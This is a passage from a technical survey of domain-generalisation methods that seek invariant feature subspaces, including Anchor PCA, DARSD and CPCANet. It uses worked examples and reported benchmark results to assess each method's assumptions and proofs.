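AJIVE's shared basis may turn out to be very small, or empty if no direction passes the threshold. Anchor PCA always returns k directions and lets the user choose how much agreement between domains should count against explained variance. It looks for the rank-k projector P that maximises

(variance explained by P, averaged over domains) − λ × (sum over domains of ‖P − P_e‖²),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second term penalises disagreement with the domains' own leading subspaces.

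This problem is easier than it looks. For two projectors of rank k, ‖P − P_e‖² = 2k − 2 tr(P P_e), where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Adding this up over E domains gives 2Ek − 2E tr(P P_avg), where P_avg is the average projector. The constant 2Ek does not affect which P is best. The explained variance is tr(P C_avg), where C_avg is the average covariance matrix, so the whole problem is to maximise tr(PM) for the target matrix

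M = C_avg + 2Eλ P_avg.

The solution is ordinary PCA on M. If λ = 0, this is pooled PCA. As λ grows, directions that many domains share move up the ranking. At λ = ∞, the method ranks directions by their eigenvalues under the average projector and uses explained variance only to break ties.

Seiter and colleagues prove that the solution for λ = ∞ contains the maximal invariant subspace, whose dimension is m. For finite λ, the first m directions converge to that subspace as λ increases. The other k − m directions are chosen to explain variance and need not be invariant, so the full output of Anchor PCA is an invariant basis only if m = k.

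In the four-dimensional example, λ = 25 gives the average projector a weight of 2 × 3 × 25 = 150. The value of b in the target matrix is then 93.3 + 150 = 243.3, and the best direction in the remaining plane reaches only 211.6. Anchor PCA therefore keeps a, b and that direction. (A weight of 1 would already be enough to bring b back, since pooled PCA dropped it by such a small margin.)

The next table gives the average reconstruction error, which is the variance outside the three kept directions. The last column shows the error after each domain's variance increases by 150 along each of its own top three directions.

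| | Original data | After the increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled PCA | 93.3 | 243.3 |
| Anchor PCA, λ = 25 | 98.5 | 163.4 |
| Anchor PCA, λ = ∞ | 113.8 | 172.5 |

Pooled PCA has the lowest error on the original data because it minimises that error. After the increase, its error is much higher than that of the other methods because b has grown in all three domains. In this example, pooled PCA is best for increases up to about 6, anchor PCA with λ = 25 is best between about 10 and 372, and λ = ∞ is best beyond that. The effect of a given λ depends on the variances in the data, so Seiter and colleagues suggest choosing λ by leaving out each source domain in turn.

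### What the worst-case theorem covers

Seiter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the variance of each source domain may grow by up to 2Eλ in any direction within its own leading subspace, so that its covariance C_e becomes C_e + Δ_e, where Δ_e lies between 0 and 2Eλ P_e. Then Anchor PCA with penalty λ has the lowest worst-case average reconstruction error among all projections onto k dimensions.

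Extra variance never lowers the error, so the worst case adds the full 2Eλ P_e to every domain's covariance. The average covariance is then C_avg + 2Eλ P_avg, which is the target matrix M, so PCA on M minimizes the worst-case error. Anchor PCA is therefore pooled PCA on the source domains with this extra variance added to each.

This guarantee applies to the average over altered source domains, not to every new domain. The only alteration it considers is more variance in directions that already had high variance. Seiter and colleagues note that it does not cover mean shifts, falls in variance or rotations of the principal subspaces.

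One might expect further rotations in the four-dimensional example, because the strong direction in the plane has turned by 50° from each domain to the next. Suppose a fourth domain is like domain 3, except that this direction has turned by another 50°. Anchor PCA with λ = ∞ then misses a variance of about 311, because the direction it dropped is only 10° from the fourth domain's strongest direction. Pooled PCA misses 120, the variance of b.

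### Drifting gas sensors

Whether the guarantee is useful depends on how real domains change. Seiter and colleagues tested Anchor PCA on 13,910 recordings from 16 chemical sensors, with each recording summarised by 128 features. The recordings span three years, and the responses of such sensors drift as they age or become contaminated. The data are divided into ten chronological batches, each treated as a domain. In the main test, the methods computed 20 directions from batches 1 to 6. A linear classifier was then trained on the same batches and tested on distinguishing six gases in batches 7 to 10.

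| | Pooled PCA | Anchor PCA, λ chosen by cross-validation | Anchor PCA, λ = ∞ | All 128 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance, batches 1–6 | 98.1% | 93.4% | 92.8% | |
| Explained variance, batches 7–10 | 75.5% | 87.1% | 87.3% | |
| Accuracy, batches 7–10 | 68.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 75.1% |

Anchor PCA explained about five percentage points less variance than pooled PCA on the early batches and almost twelve points more on the later ones. Its classification accuracy was seven points higher.

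Anchor PCA had almost no advantage over a classifier that used all 128 features. Reducing the data to 20 pooled directions lowered accuracy, and Anchor PCA mostly avoided that loss. But the classifier on all the features was more accurate on batches 7, 8 and 10. Anchor PCA with λ = ∞ caught up on average only because of batch 9, where it was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the classifier on all the features. The experiment therefore supports Anchor PCA as a better way to compress data from several domains, but it gives little support to the idea that removing the directions that drift makes a classifier more accurate.

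Seiter and colleagues also varied the number of source batches from three to eight and set k to 10, 20 or 30. With λ = ∞, Anchor PCA explained more variance on the later batches than pooled PCA in 16 of these 18 configurations. Pooled PCA explained more in the other two, which used batches 1 to 8 as sources with k = 20 and k = 30.

Batch 9 caused both losses. A single direction accounts for 92.4% of its variance, and Anchor PCA captured only part of that direction. The table shows the explained variance in the two configurations.

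| | Batch 9, k = 20 | Batch 9, k = 30 | Batch 10, k = 20 | Batch 10, k = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled PCA | 94.8% | 99.1% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| Anchor PCA, λ = ∞ | 68.1% | 73.3% | 95.9% | 98.0% |

Batch 9 was also where Anchor PCA gained most over pooled PCA in the main test, but the sources now included batches 7 and 8. Those two batches probably varied strongly along batch 9's main direction, which would be enough to raise the average variance along that direction but not to make it common to all eight batches. Because drift is gradual, the latest batches may be a better guide to the next one than what all the batches share, but averaging the projectors ignores the order of the domains.

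The advantage was less consistent in a second test, on the daily returns of 49 US industries. The source domains were five five-year periods from 1970 to 1994, and the targets were the six periods from 1995 to 2024. With k = 2, Anchor PCA explained an average of 55.7% of the variance in the target periods, compared with 51.8% for pooled PCA, and it explained more in all six periods. With k between 3 and 10, the two differed by at most 0.25 percentage points. For every k from 3 to 6, cross-validation set λ to 0, which makes Anchor PCA identical to pooled PCA.

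### Looking for constant means and variances

AJIVE and Anchor PCA both rank directions by variance before they compare domains, which causes errors in the three-coordinate example with k = 2. Domain A's leading plane contains the noise in coordinate 3 and a 1-to-2 blend of coordinates 1 and 2. Domain B's leading plane contains an equal blend of coordinates 1 and 2 and a second direction that is arbitrary because of a tie.

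Two planes in three dimensions always share at least a line, so the average projector has an eigenvalue of 1 whatever the data look like. Which line it is depends on the tie:

- If coordinate 3 wins, the "invariant" direction is coordinate 3 itself, and the projection contains no information about the label.
- If the difference between coordinates 1 and 2 wins, the invariant direction is A's blend. Its mean is 2.2y in A, 1.3y in B and −1.3y in the new domain, where a classifier trained on it would be right only 9% of the time.

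With d features and E domains, the k-dimensional leading subspaces must share at least d − E(d − k) dimensions, so eigenvalues of 1 are evidence of real agreement only if there are more of them than that minimum.

Stationary subspace analysis, an older method from 2009, does not use the ranking by variance. It treats a recording such as an EEG as a linear mixture of stationary and non-stationary sources, cuts the recording into epochs, and looks for projections whose mean and covariance are the same in every epoch. The aim was similar to that of domain generalisation. *Stationary subspace analysis* notes that we cannot estimate classifiers reliably when the distribution changes over time. Müller, von Bünau and colleagues (2011) published an implementation in *The Stationary Subspace Analysis Toolbox*.

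The method applies just as well to domains that are not in order of time. Király, von Bünau and colleagues (2011), in *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*, write the problem as a set of equations. They first shift and rescale the features so that one data set has mean 0 and covariance I. A direction v with constant mean and variance must then satisfy

v^T μ_i = 0 and v^T (C_i − I) v = 0

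for each of the other data sets i, with mean μ_i and covariance C_i. The usual approach is to minimise the differences between the data sets step by step, but the search can get stuck at a direction that is only locally the best. Király and colleagues instead solve the equations by algebra, with a least-squares approximation to allow for errors in the estimated covariances.

Coordinate 1 passes this test, since it has mean 0 and variance 2 in both A and B. The direction (3, −2, 0)/√13 also passes, with variance 14/13 in both domains. But given the label, its mean is −0.28y in A and +0.28y in B, so its relation to the label reverses even though its overall mean and variance stay the same. Adding the new domain, where its variance is 62/13, to the sources would rule it out. Comparing the means separately for each label would also rule it out, using only A and B.

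## How does a neural network learn the split during training?

AJIVE, Anchor PCA and stationary subspace analysis take the feature vectors as given. A neural network can adjust its features and the split together, so it may learn features that are easier to separate. But it can also reach a low training loss without separating anything. So for each design, we need to find which loss term, if any, requires the chosen directions to be invariant.

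### Two earlier designs

Bousmalis and colleagues introduced *Domain Separation Networks* in 2016 for domain adaptation with labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Every image passes through a shared encoder, which serves both domains, and through a private encoder that belongs to its own domain. A decoder rebuilds the image from the sum of the two outputs, while the classifier receives only the shared output. One loss term makes the shared features of the two domains hard to tell apart, and another keeps the shared and private features separate:

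‖H_shared^T H_private‖².

The rows of the two matrices are the shared and private features of the images in a batch, so each entry of the product is the sum, over those images, of one shared coordinate times one private coordinate. Penalising the product discourages correlation between coordinates, which is different from requiring the two subspaces to be at right angles. In the three-coordinate example, the correct split puts coordinate 1 in the shared part and coordinates 2 and 3 in the private part. This split incurs a penalty because coordinates 1 and 2 both depend on the label, and their product averages 2 in domain A. The term that matches the shared features is also computed without labels, which causes the problems described earlier.

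Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, split the weights of the final classifier instead of the features. Their method needs several labelled source domains. It writes the weights for domain e as

w_e = w_common + W_specific γ_e,

where the few columns of W_specific are the same for all domains, γ_e says how much of each column domain e uses, and w_common is at right angles to all of them. On a new domain, the classifier uses w_common alone.

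The three-coordinate example shows why the right angle matters. The best log-odds weights are (2, 4, 0) in A and (2, 2, 0) in B. They differ only along coordinate 2, so W_specific is the single column (0, 1, 0), and w_common has to be (2, 0, 0) to be at a right angle to it. That classifier uses only coordinate 1 and is 84.1% accurate in the new domain. The plain average of the two weight vectors, (2, 3, 0), would be only 13% accurate there.

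This works because coordinate 2 happens to have different weights in A and B. If the weights had been the same, the method would have put coordinate 2 in the common part.

### DARSD's projection step

DARSD, whose decomposition of f into B_inv w_inv and B_spe w_spe we have already met, makes the basis itself a trainable part of the network. Cai and colleagues designed it for one labelled source domain and one unlabelled target domain, such as two people wearing the same sensor. A convolutional network turns each recording into a feature vector f of length 128, and the basis B is a 128 × 24 matrix. The network then does the following:

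1. It computes the 24 coordinates w = B^T f.
2. It applies a softmax, which replaces each coordinate by its exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies these weights by B to get a rebuilt feature of length 128.

Without the softmax in step 2, the result would be the projection BB^T f. Cai and colleagues prove that this projection extracts the invariant part when B spans the true invariant subspace, but their proof does not cover the version with the softmax.

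With two basis vectors b_1 and b_2 and coordinates 2 and −1, the plain projection is 2b_1 − b_2, while the softmax version is about 0.95b_1 + 0.05b_2. Repeating the plain projection changes nothing, because the point is already in the subspace, but repeating the softmax step gives about 0.71b_1 + 0.29b_2. Adding the same constant to every coordinate doesn't change the softmax weights, and the weights are always positive. DARSD's rebuilt features lie in the span of B, but only in the small part of it made up of weighted averages of B's columns.

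Cai and colleagues use the softmax to suppress domain-specific content that has leaked into B. They assume that invariant content dominates the coordinates, so that emphasising large coordinates over small ones removes mostly noise. But size is a poor guide to invariance, as the noise in coordinate 3 of our example shows. A softmax also doesn't always emphasise the larger coordinate. It turns coordinates of 0.2 and 0.1 into weights of 0.525 and 0.475, which are closer together.

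### Where the pressure towards invariance comes from

Like the domain-adversarial network described earlier, DARSD trains its features to fool a second network, the discriminator. DARSD's discriminator is trained to distinguish original features from rebuilt ones, rather than source features from target features. It receives both kinds from both domains and doesn't need domain labels.

To fool this discriminator, the network must lose as little as possible when it rebuilds the features. If a phone's sensor noise shows up in the original features, a rebuilt feature without it is easier to spot, so this loss encourages the network to keep the noise. Cai and colleagues justify the loss by again assuming that invariant content makes up most of f. They also say it ensures invariance, but it cannot do so by itself. In their sensitivity test, they attribute the decline at high weights on the adversarial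 loss to domain-specific information entering the basis.

The softmax also limits what this loss can achieve. Because of it, the rebuilding step at least halves the distance between any two feature vectors when the columns of B are orthonormal. If the rebuilt features had exactly the same distribution as the originals, their spread would be both unchanged and at least halved, which is possible only if all the features are identical. Only features that are useless for classification can therefore completely fool the discriminator, and the other losses have to prevent this collapse.

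Those other losses align classes across the two domains. For each class, DARSD keeps a prototype, which is a running average of the rebuilt source features with that label. It gives every target feature the label of the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, and treats this pseudo-label as reliable if the similarity is high enough. The share of target features that it trusts starts at 10% and grows as training goes on. (The paper's formula describes this quantity as a minimum similarity, but a rising minimum would admit fewer features, which contradicts its stated aim of including more.)

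Three contrastive losses, which pull chosen pairs of features together and push other pairs apart, then use these labels:

- The supervised loss pulls together source features and trusted target features with the same label, whichever domain they come from.
- The self-supervised loss pulls each remaining target feature towards an altered copy of the same recording.
- The anti-divergence loss pulls each remaining target feature towards the most similar source feature.

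The supervised loss promotes label-conditional invariance, which is the right property when the activity causes the signal. But in the target domain it relies on guessed labels, called pseudo-labels. Suppose A is the source, the new domain of our example is the target, and the basis still keeps all three coordinates. The prototypes in A lie along (1, 2, 0) and its opposite, so, ignoring the softmax, a target reading's pseudo-label is the sign of the sum of coordinate 1 and twice coordinate 2. In the new domain that sum averages −3y, and 91% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The supervised loss would then pull the target's positive cases towards the source's negative ones. With a basis containing only coordinate 2, these wrongly paired cases would appear perfectly matched.

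DARSD can work if the domains are similar enough at the start for most of the first pseudo-labels to be correct. That is more plausible for data from two people walking with the same phone than for our example.

### Results on motion and vibration data

Cai and colleagues compared DARSD with 12 other adaptation methods on 53 transfers from one domain to another, drawn from four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks, WISDM, HAR and HHAR, contain motion readings from people doing six activities, and each person is a domain. The fourth, MFD, contains vibration signals from machine bearings under four working conditions. Cai and colleagues scored each method by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A class's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are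 right.

| | Transfers | DARSD best in | DARSD's average rank | Next best average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WISDM | 19 | 15 | 1.42 | 3.32 |
| HAR | 11 | 6 | 1.64 | 3.64 |
| HHAR | 13 | 9 | 1.31 | 3.38 |
| MFD | 10 | 5 | 2.10 | 3.10 |

DARSD was best in 35 of the 53 transfers and had the best average rank on every benchmark. On WISDM, its macro-F1 averaged 0.685 over the 19 transfers, compared with 0.585 for CADT, the next best method. On MFD, it averaged 0.796, compared with 0.753 for CDAN, an adversarial method from 2018.

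Results varied widely between individual transfers. On WISDM, DARSD scored 0.883 from person 12 to person 19, while the best other method scored 0.532. From person 10 to person 21, DARSD scored 0.392, while two older methods scored 0.694. WISDM's test sets have between 30 and 132 recordings per person, so in the smallest ones a single recording changes accuracy by over three percentage points. Averaging each score over ten training runs reduces the effect of random initialisation, but not of having so few test recordings.

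The comparison includes 12 other adaptation methods but no network trained on the source domain alone. It therefore shows that DARSD performs better than the other methods, but not how much any of them improves on using no adaptation.

### Leakage or failed training?

The ablation, which removes parts of the method one by one, gives more direct evidence about the basis. Cai and colleagues ran it on five randomly chosen transfers. The table shows macro-F1.

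| | WISDM 12 → 19 | WISDM 2 → 28 | HAR 20 → 6 | HHAR 8 → 6 | HHAR 7 → 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No basis, no adversarial loss | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.667 | 0.052 | 0.055 |
| No adversarial loss | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.866 | 0.808 | 0.749 |
| No self-supervised or anti-divergence loss | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.708 |
| No anti-divergence loss | 0.831 | 0.783 | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.782 |
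| Full method | 0.883 | 0.822 | 0.967 | 0.844 | 0.813 |

Adding the basis improved the score by far the most. The adversarial loss raised it by another 0.06 on average, and the self-supervised loss on uncertain target features raised it by 0.11 compared with a version without that loss. The anti-divergence loss helped in four of the five transfers and slightly hurt in the other.

The two HHAR scores in the first row match those of a classifier that always predicts the same one of six classes. If that class makes up a share p of the test data, the classifier's accuracy is p. Its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p) for that class and 0 for the other five, so its macro-F1 is one sixth of 2p/(1 + p). The reported accuracies in these two transfers are 0.183 and 0.199, for which the formula gives 0.052 and 0.055, exactly the reported scores. The scores therefore do not fit a reading of the first row as a measure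 of leakage, in which domain-specific content reaches the classifier and ruins it when the basis is missing.

The network without the basis almost certainly gave every target recording the same label, which looks much more like collapsed training than leakage. Leakage would more likely leave a classifier that still separates some activities and confuses others. The 12 rival methods also lack DARSD's basis, yet they all scored at least 0.33 on both transfers.

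The other three transfers are a fairer comparison, since the network without the basis did learn something there. On WISDM 12 → 19, its accuracy was 72.7% but its macro-F1 was only 0.435, which suggests that it mostly missed the rarer activities. Even on these transfers, the gain might not come from removing domain-specific directions, because the basis and the softmax also force every feature into a small bounded region, which changes how the contrastive losses behave. The ablation doesn't test a fixed random basis with the same softmax, which would show how much of the gain comes from bounding the features.

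Cai and colleagues also plot the rebuilt features in two dimensions, where source and target features of the same class overlap. The supervised loss directly pulls these features together, so we would expect them to overlap even if the basis had not isolated an invariant subspace.

### Common principal components inside a network

With several source domains, a network can compare their covariance matrices directly, as the methods in the previous section do. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *CPCANet*, build an image classifier around common principal component analysis, a statistical model from the 1980s. The model assumes that a single orthogonal matrix β makes every domain's covariance matrix diagonal:

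β^T C_e β = Λ_e for every domain e.

All the domains share the same principal directions, which are the columns of β, but the variances along those directions, the diagonal entries of Λ_e, may differ between domains. This requirement is weaker than the one in CORAL, an older method that tries to make the covariance matrices equal.

The estimate of β minimises the sum of the log variances along its columns across all domains, with each domain weighted by its sample size. The product of a covariance matrix's diagonal entries is never smaller than its determinant, and equals it only if the matrix is diagonal. Rotating the basis does not change the determinant, so if some basis makes every domain's covariance matrix diagonal, the minimum is reached there. In domain B, for example, coordinates 1 and 2 both have variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The product of the variances is 4 in the original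 coordinates and 3 along the principal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

For our example it does not. The principal directions of coordinates 1 and 2 are (1, 2) and (2, −1) in A, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) in B. The only principal direction the two domains share is coordinate 3, the noise. A network could learn other features that fit the model better, but the model does not use labels, so it gives no reason to prefer coordinate 1.

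CPCANet starts from a standard image network, ResNet-50, which gives 2,048 features per image. A linear layer reduces these to 256, and the network computes a covariance matrix for each source domain in the current batch. Three steps of gradient descent, built into the network as layers, then turn the basis towards one that makes all the matrices more nearly diagonal. A small additional network chooses the step sizes. The training loss adds a penalty on whatever remains off the diagonal. (Halving all 256 features would divide this penalty by 16, so the network can also reduce it without aligning anything.)

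Ordinary gradient steps would destroy the orthogonality of β. CPCANet avoids this with the Cayley transform,

β = (I − ½A)(I + ½A)^−1,

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that A^T = −A. Every such A gives an orthogonal β, so the network can adjust the entries above A's diagonal freely. In two dimensions there is just one of these entries. If it is 1, the transform gives

| | |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.8 |
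| 0.8 | 0.6 |

which is a rotation by about 53°. Setting A to zero gives the identity matrix, and this is where the three steps start.

β has 256 rows and 256 columns, and CPCANet keeps all of them. Its projector ββ^T is therefore the identity. Multiplying by β^T rotates the 256 features but removes none of them, and the next layer could undo the rotation. Chen and Seghouane write that the projection suppresses spurious correlations specific to a domain, but a rotation cannot do that. The only reduction in dimension is the linear layer before it, which has no such requirement of its own.

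The classifier receives the original 2,048 features, adjusted using the rotated ones. Two small networks take the rotated features and compute a multiplier between 0 and 2 and a shift for each original feature. Chen and Seghouane chose this because classifying from only 256 features would lose fine detail. At the start of training the multipliers are all 1 and the shifts are all 0, so the network begins as an ordinary classifier. It may learn to scale down unstable features, but the design does not force it to. CPCANet is therefore better described as a regularised network than as one that divides its features into invariant and domain-specific parts.

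### Why small batches are a problem

Each batch has 32 images per domain. Once their mean is subtracted, the 32 feature vectors span at most 31 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 225 of the 256 directions and the covariance matrix is singular. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the estimation criterion no longer has a minimum. CPCANet adds a small constant to a denominator in the gradient to keep the calculation stable. Classical common principal component analysis avoids the problem by requiring more samples than features in every domain.

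Each benchmark has three source domains, and even together their data span at most 93 of the 256 dimensions in a batch. The batch provides no information about the other 163.

The successor method avoids covariance matrices. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) replaces the basis that CPCANet recomputes for every batch with a single basis that the network learns throughout training. For 128 features, the Cayley transform needs 8,128 free numbers. The new loss measures how widely each domain's features spread along each column of β, using the average absolute distance from the median, which is less sensitive to outliers than the variance. It rewards a large spread, with the highest weight on the first column and steadily lower weights on the rest.

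Chen and Seghouane introduce the unequal weights because rotating a basis does not change the total variance, so equal weights would not favor one basis over another. This argument does not hold for absolute distances, because their total does change with rotation.

The new loss solves the problem of singular matrices, but it no longer compares domains, because it contains no term for agreement between them. If we use squared distances from the mean instead of absolute distances from the median, the best basis consists of the eigenvectors of the average covariance matrix, in order of variance. This is pooled PCA, which a single high-variance domain can dominate. Absolute distances reduce this effect but do not remove it. As before, the basis is a square matrix that discards nothing.

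### Comparison with plain training

The usual baseline for domain generalisation is plain training, which pools the labelled data from all source domains and minimises the average classification loss. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared this baseline with other methods in a test suite called DomainBed, which gave all methods the same data, network and tuning effort. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average across seven datasets.

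Chen and Seghouane used four of those datasets. PACS has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and VLCS has photos from four collections. OfficeHome shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, and TerraIncognita has photos of wild animals from cameras at four locations. For each dataset, they trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. They also retrained earlier methods, including CORAL and RDM, with the same settings. RDM matches the distributions of losses across domains instead of the distributions of features. The table gives the accuracies they report with ResNet-50.

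| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 84.1% | 74.5% | 67.1% | 49.0% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 82.9% | 75.6% | 67.3% | 41.6% | 66.9% |
| RDM | 85.3% | 74.6% | 68.0% | 49.5% | 69.4% |
| CPCANet | 85.5% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 47.4% | 69.5% |
| Projection-pursuit version | 85.1% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.2% |

On average, CPCANet gained 0.8 points over plain training, and its successor gained 0.5. Both did better on three datasets and worse on TerraIncognita. RDM, which does not involve finding a subspace, did about as well. CPCANet gained on PACS and VLCS and lost on TerraIncognita, while Zhong and colleagues found the reverse for their network's invariant features, so the results do not show one type of shift for which invariant features reliably help.

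Even the 0.8 points may overstate the gain. Chen and Seghouane tried 24 combinations of the numbers of features and gradient steps, and used the best one, 256 features and three steps, for the main comparison. Average accuracy over the four datasets ranged from 68.0% to 69.5% across the 24 combinations, with a mean of 68.8%, almost the same as plain training. With two or four steps instead of three, CPCANet also averaged 68.8%. Most of the advantage could therefore come from picking the best of many similar results.

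Changing the image network made a larger difference. With a small version of VMamba, a more recent architecture, CPCANet averaged 73.4%, 3.9 points more than with ResNet-50. The tables include no results for plain training with VMamba, so they do not show whether the common basis contributed to this result. DGMamba, another method that uses the same small VMamba, averages 75.8% in published results. Chen and Seghouane attribute such gaps to differences in training set-up.

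Training set-up can matter more than the choice of method. In the DomainBed results, CORAL averaged 70.3% on these four datasets and plain training 68.9%. When Chen and Seghouane retrained both, CORAL fell to 66.9%, while plain training hardly changed, at 68.7%. Of the 12 earlier methods they retrained, only RDM beat plain training by more than 0.2 points, and two were behind by more than 3 points. Five years after DomainBed, its main finding still holds in these tests, and CPCANet's lead is within the same one-point margin.

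## When does projection recover the invariant part?

Benchmark accuracy cannot show whether a network has found the invariant subspace, because accuracy can rise or fall for many other reasons. A proof could, but it would have to show both that projecting onto the right basis gives the invariant part and that the data determine which basis is right. The first is easy to prove, but the second requires much stronger assumptions.

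### The projection theorem for DARSD

Cai and colleagues prove the first step in the appendix to their paper on DARSD. As before, every feature vector is f = B_inv w_inv + B_spe w_spe. Let B_obs be the learned basis, with as many columns as B_inv, and suppose that

B_inv^T B_obs = I and B_spe^T B_obs = 0.

Then B_obs^T f equals w_inv exactly. The proof is one line:

B_obs^T f = (B_obs^T B_inv) w_inv + (B_obs^T B_spe) w_spe = I w_inv + 0 w_spe = w_inv.

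Cai and colleagues state only the first condition as an assumption, and write that it implies the second. It does not. B_inv and B_spe together span the whole space, so any learned basis is a combination of the two. The first condition fixes the invariant part of that combination but leaves the rest free:

B_obs = B_inv + B_spe C, for any matrix C.

The output is then B_obs^T f = w_inv + C^T w_spe, and the second term is leakage.

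In the three-coordinate example, the column (1, 0.75, 0) meets the first condition because its inner product with the invariant direction (1, 0, 0) is 1. For the reading (1.4, 2.3, −4.0), the output should be 1.4, but it is 1.4 + 0.75 × 2.3 = 3.125, and more than half of that comes from the spurious coordinate. Scaling this column to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), the direction whose average had the wrong sign in the new domain.

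Requiring the columns of B_obs to be orthonormal removes the leakage. Multiplying out gives B_obs^T B_obs = I + C^T C, which equals I only if C = 0. But then B_obs = B_inv, so the theorem assumes that the network has already found the true basis, column by column. (For projecting, any other orthonormal basis of the same subspace would do just as well.)

The theorem is therefore correct for an orthonormal basis, but it gives no reason to think that training will find the right one. DARSD's training loss also has no term that keeps the columns orthonormal, so the network would have to enforce this in some other way.

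### How a small angle becomes leakage

A learned basis will always be slightly off. Suppose the invariant subspace has one dimension and the learned direction is at an angle φ to it, tilted towards some domain-specific direction. The projected coordinate is then

cos φ × (invariant coordinate) + sin φ × (domain-specific coordinate).

With more dimensions, the same thing happens along each principal angle. The length of the leakage is at most the length of w_spe times the sine of the largest principal angle.

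The effect of the angle depends on how much the domain-specific part varies relative to the invariant part. If the domain-specific part's standard deviation is ten times that of the invariant part and the two are uncorrelated, an angle of only 5° makes 43% of the projected coordinate's variance domain-specific.

In the three-coordinate example, we can tilt the learned direction from coordinate 1 towards coordinate 2 and predict the label from the sign of the projection onto it.

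| Angle from coordinate 1 | Accuracy in domain A | Accuracy in the new domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5° | 87.9% | 79.4% |
| 10° | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| 20° | 94.8% | 60.1% |
| 37° | 97.7% | 34.5% |

Beyond about 27°, the rule does worse than guessing in the new domain. Accuracy in domain A rises all the way down the table, so training a network to predict the label there favors tilting its basis in the wrong direction.

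### Do the data determine the subspace?

Yang and Ma study this question for AJIVE, which looks for directions that all the domains' leading subspaces share. In their model, each domain's data consist of a part in the shared subspace, a part in the domain's own subspace, which is orthogonal to the shared one, and noise. A domain's signal space is the span of its data before noise is added. Without noise, the data determine the shared subspace if it is exactly the intersection of all the signal spaces, which requires two conditions.

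- Faithfulness: every domain's signal space contains every shared direction.
- Exhaustiveness: no direction belongs to the own subspaces of all the domains.

Faithfulness can fail even when a shared direction is present in every domain. Take the three-coordinate example and count only unit noise as noise. In domain A, the signal in coordinates 1 and 2 is y and 2y, so it always lies along (1, 2, 0). In domain B it always lies along (1, 1, 0). Neither signal space contains (1, 0, 0), which is the direction we want, and the two have no direction in common. (Domain A's also contains coordinate 3, whose extra noise counts as signal here.)

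Faithfulness fails here because the label alone drives both coordinates, so within each domain they only vary together. To satisfy it, coordinate 1 would need some variation of its own. In motion data, for instance, an invariant feature might also vary with walking speed while the spurious one does not. Spurious features are correlated with the label by definition, so this condition deserves close attention.

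Exhaustiveness fails if, for example, every phone in the source domains has the same sensor fault. The fault then adds a direction to every signal space, and nothing in the data distinguishes that direction from one that belongs to walking. The condition applies to all domains together rather than to each pair, so two phones may share a fault as long as a third does not have it.

Neither condition mentions labels, so a direction in the shared subspace can still relate to the label differently from one domain to the next.

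Lazzaretto and colleagues use another method to separate constant regression weights from changing ones. They look for a rotation that gives the covariance matrices at all time points the same block-diagonal structure, with the smallest possible blocks, and then sort the blocks by whether their weights change. The split is unique if the blocks are unique.

Even when the split is unique, the invariant part may be useless for predicting y. In the three-coordinate example, coordinates 1 and 2 have to stay in one block because their principal directions differ between A and B. The best weights for predicting y from them change from (1/6, 1/3) in A to (1/3, 1/3) in B, so the whole block counts as changing. That leaves only coordinate 3 in the invariant part, and its weight is zero in both A and B.

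### Misalignment

Exhaustiveness either holds or fails, but with noisy data it also matters how nearly it fails. Yang and Ma measure this with the average of the projectors onto the domains' own subspaces. If its largest eigenvalue is 1 − θ, then θ is the misalignment. Two extreme cases show the range:

- If the own subspaces of all domains have a direction in common, that direction has eigenvalue 1, so θ = 0. The data then cannot determine the shared subspace.
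- If the own subspaces are all at right angles to one another, the largest eigenvalue is 1/E for E domains, so θ = 1 − 1/E. This is 0.5 for two domains and 0.9 for ten.

Most cases fall in between. If two domains each have one direction of their own, and the angle between these directions is φ, then θ = (1 − cos φ)/2, which is 0.15 at 45° and 0.008 at 10°. In the four-dimensional example from Seiter and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue, excluding those of the shared directions, was 0.61, so θ is 0.39.

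*Personalized PCA* (2022), which separates global from local features in data held in different places, also requires this largest eigenvalue to be below 1. AJIVE's average projector includes the shared directions, which have eigenvalue 1, while all other directions have eigenvalues of at most 1 − θ. The gap between the two groups is therefore at least θ, and it must be detectable despite the noise.

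A three-dimensional example shows why a small gap θ is a problem. Each of two domains has a plane as its signal space, spanned by a shared direction and a domain-specific direction. The planes cross along the shared direction. Suppose an estimation error tilts one plane by 1° about its domain-specific direction. If the two domain-specific directions are 90° apart, the crossing line moves by 1°. If they are 10° apart, the planes almost coincide and the line moves by 5.7°. When θ is small, the error is multiplied by about 1/(2√θ).

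### How the error depends on noise and the number of domains

Yang and Ma prove a bound on AJIVE's error, measured as the sine of the largest principal angle between the estimated and true shared subspaces. This is the same quantity that limits leakage. The bound is easiest to read when each domain has about as many samples as features, the signal has similar strength in all its directions, and the subspaces are small. Let d be the number of features, m the dimension of the shared subspace and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Let s be the smallest non-zero singular value of any domain's noise-free data matrix. The relative noise is ρ = σ√d / s. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

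(ρ/√E) × √(1 + m/(dθ)) + ρ² / (θ × min(1, Eθ)),

provided that ρ is well below both √θ and θ√E.

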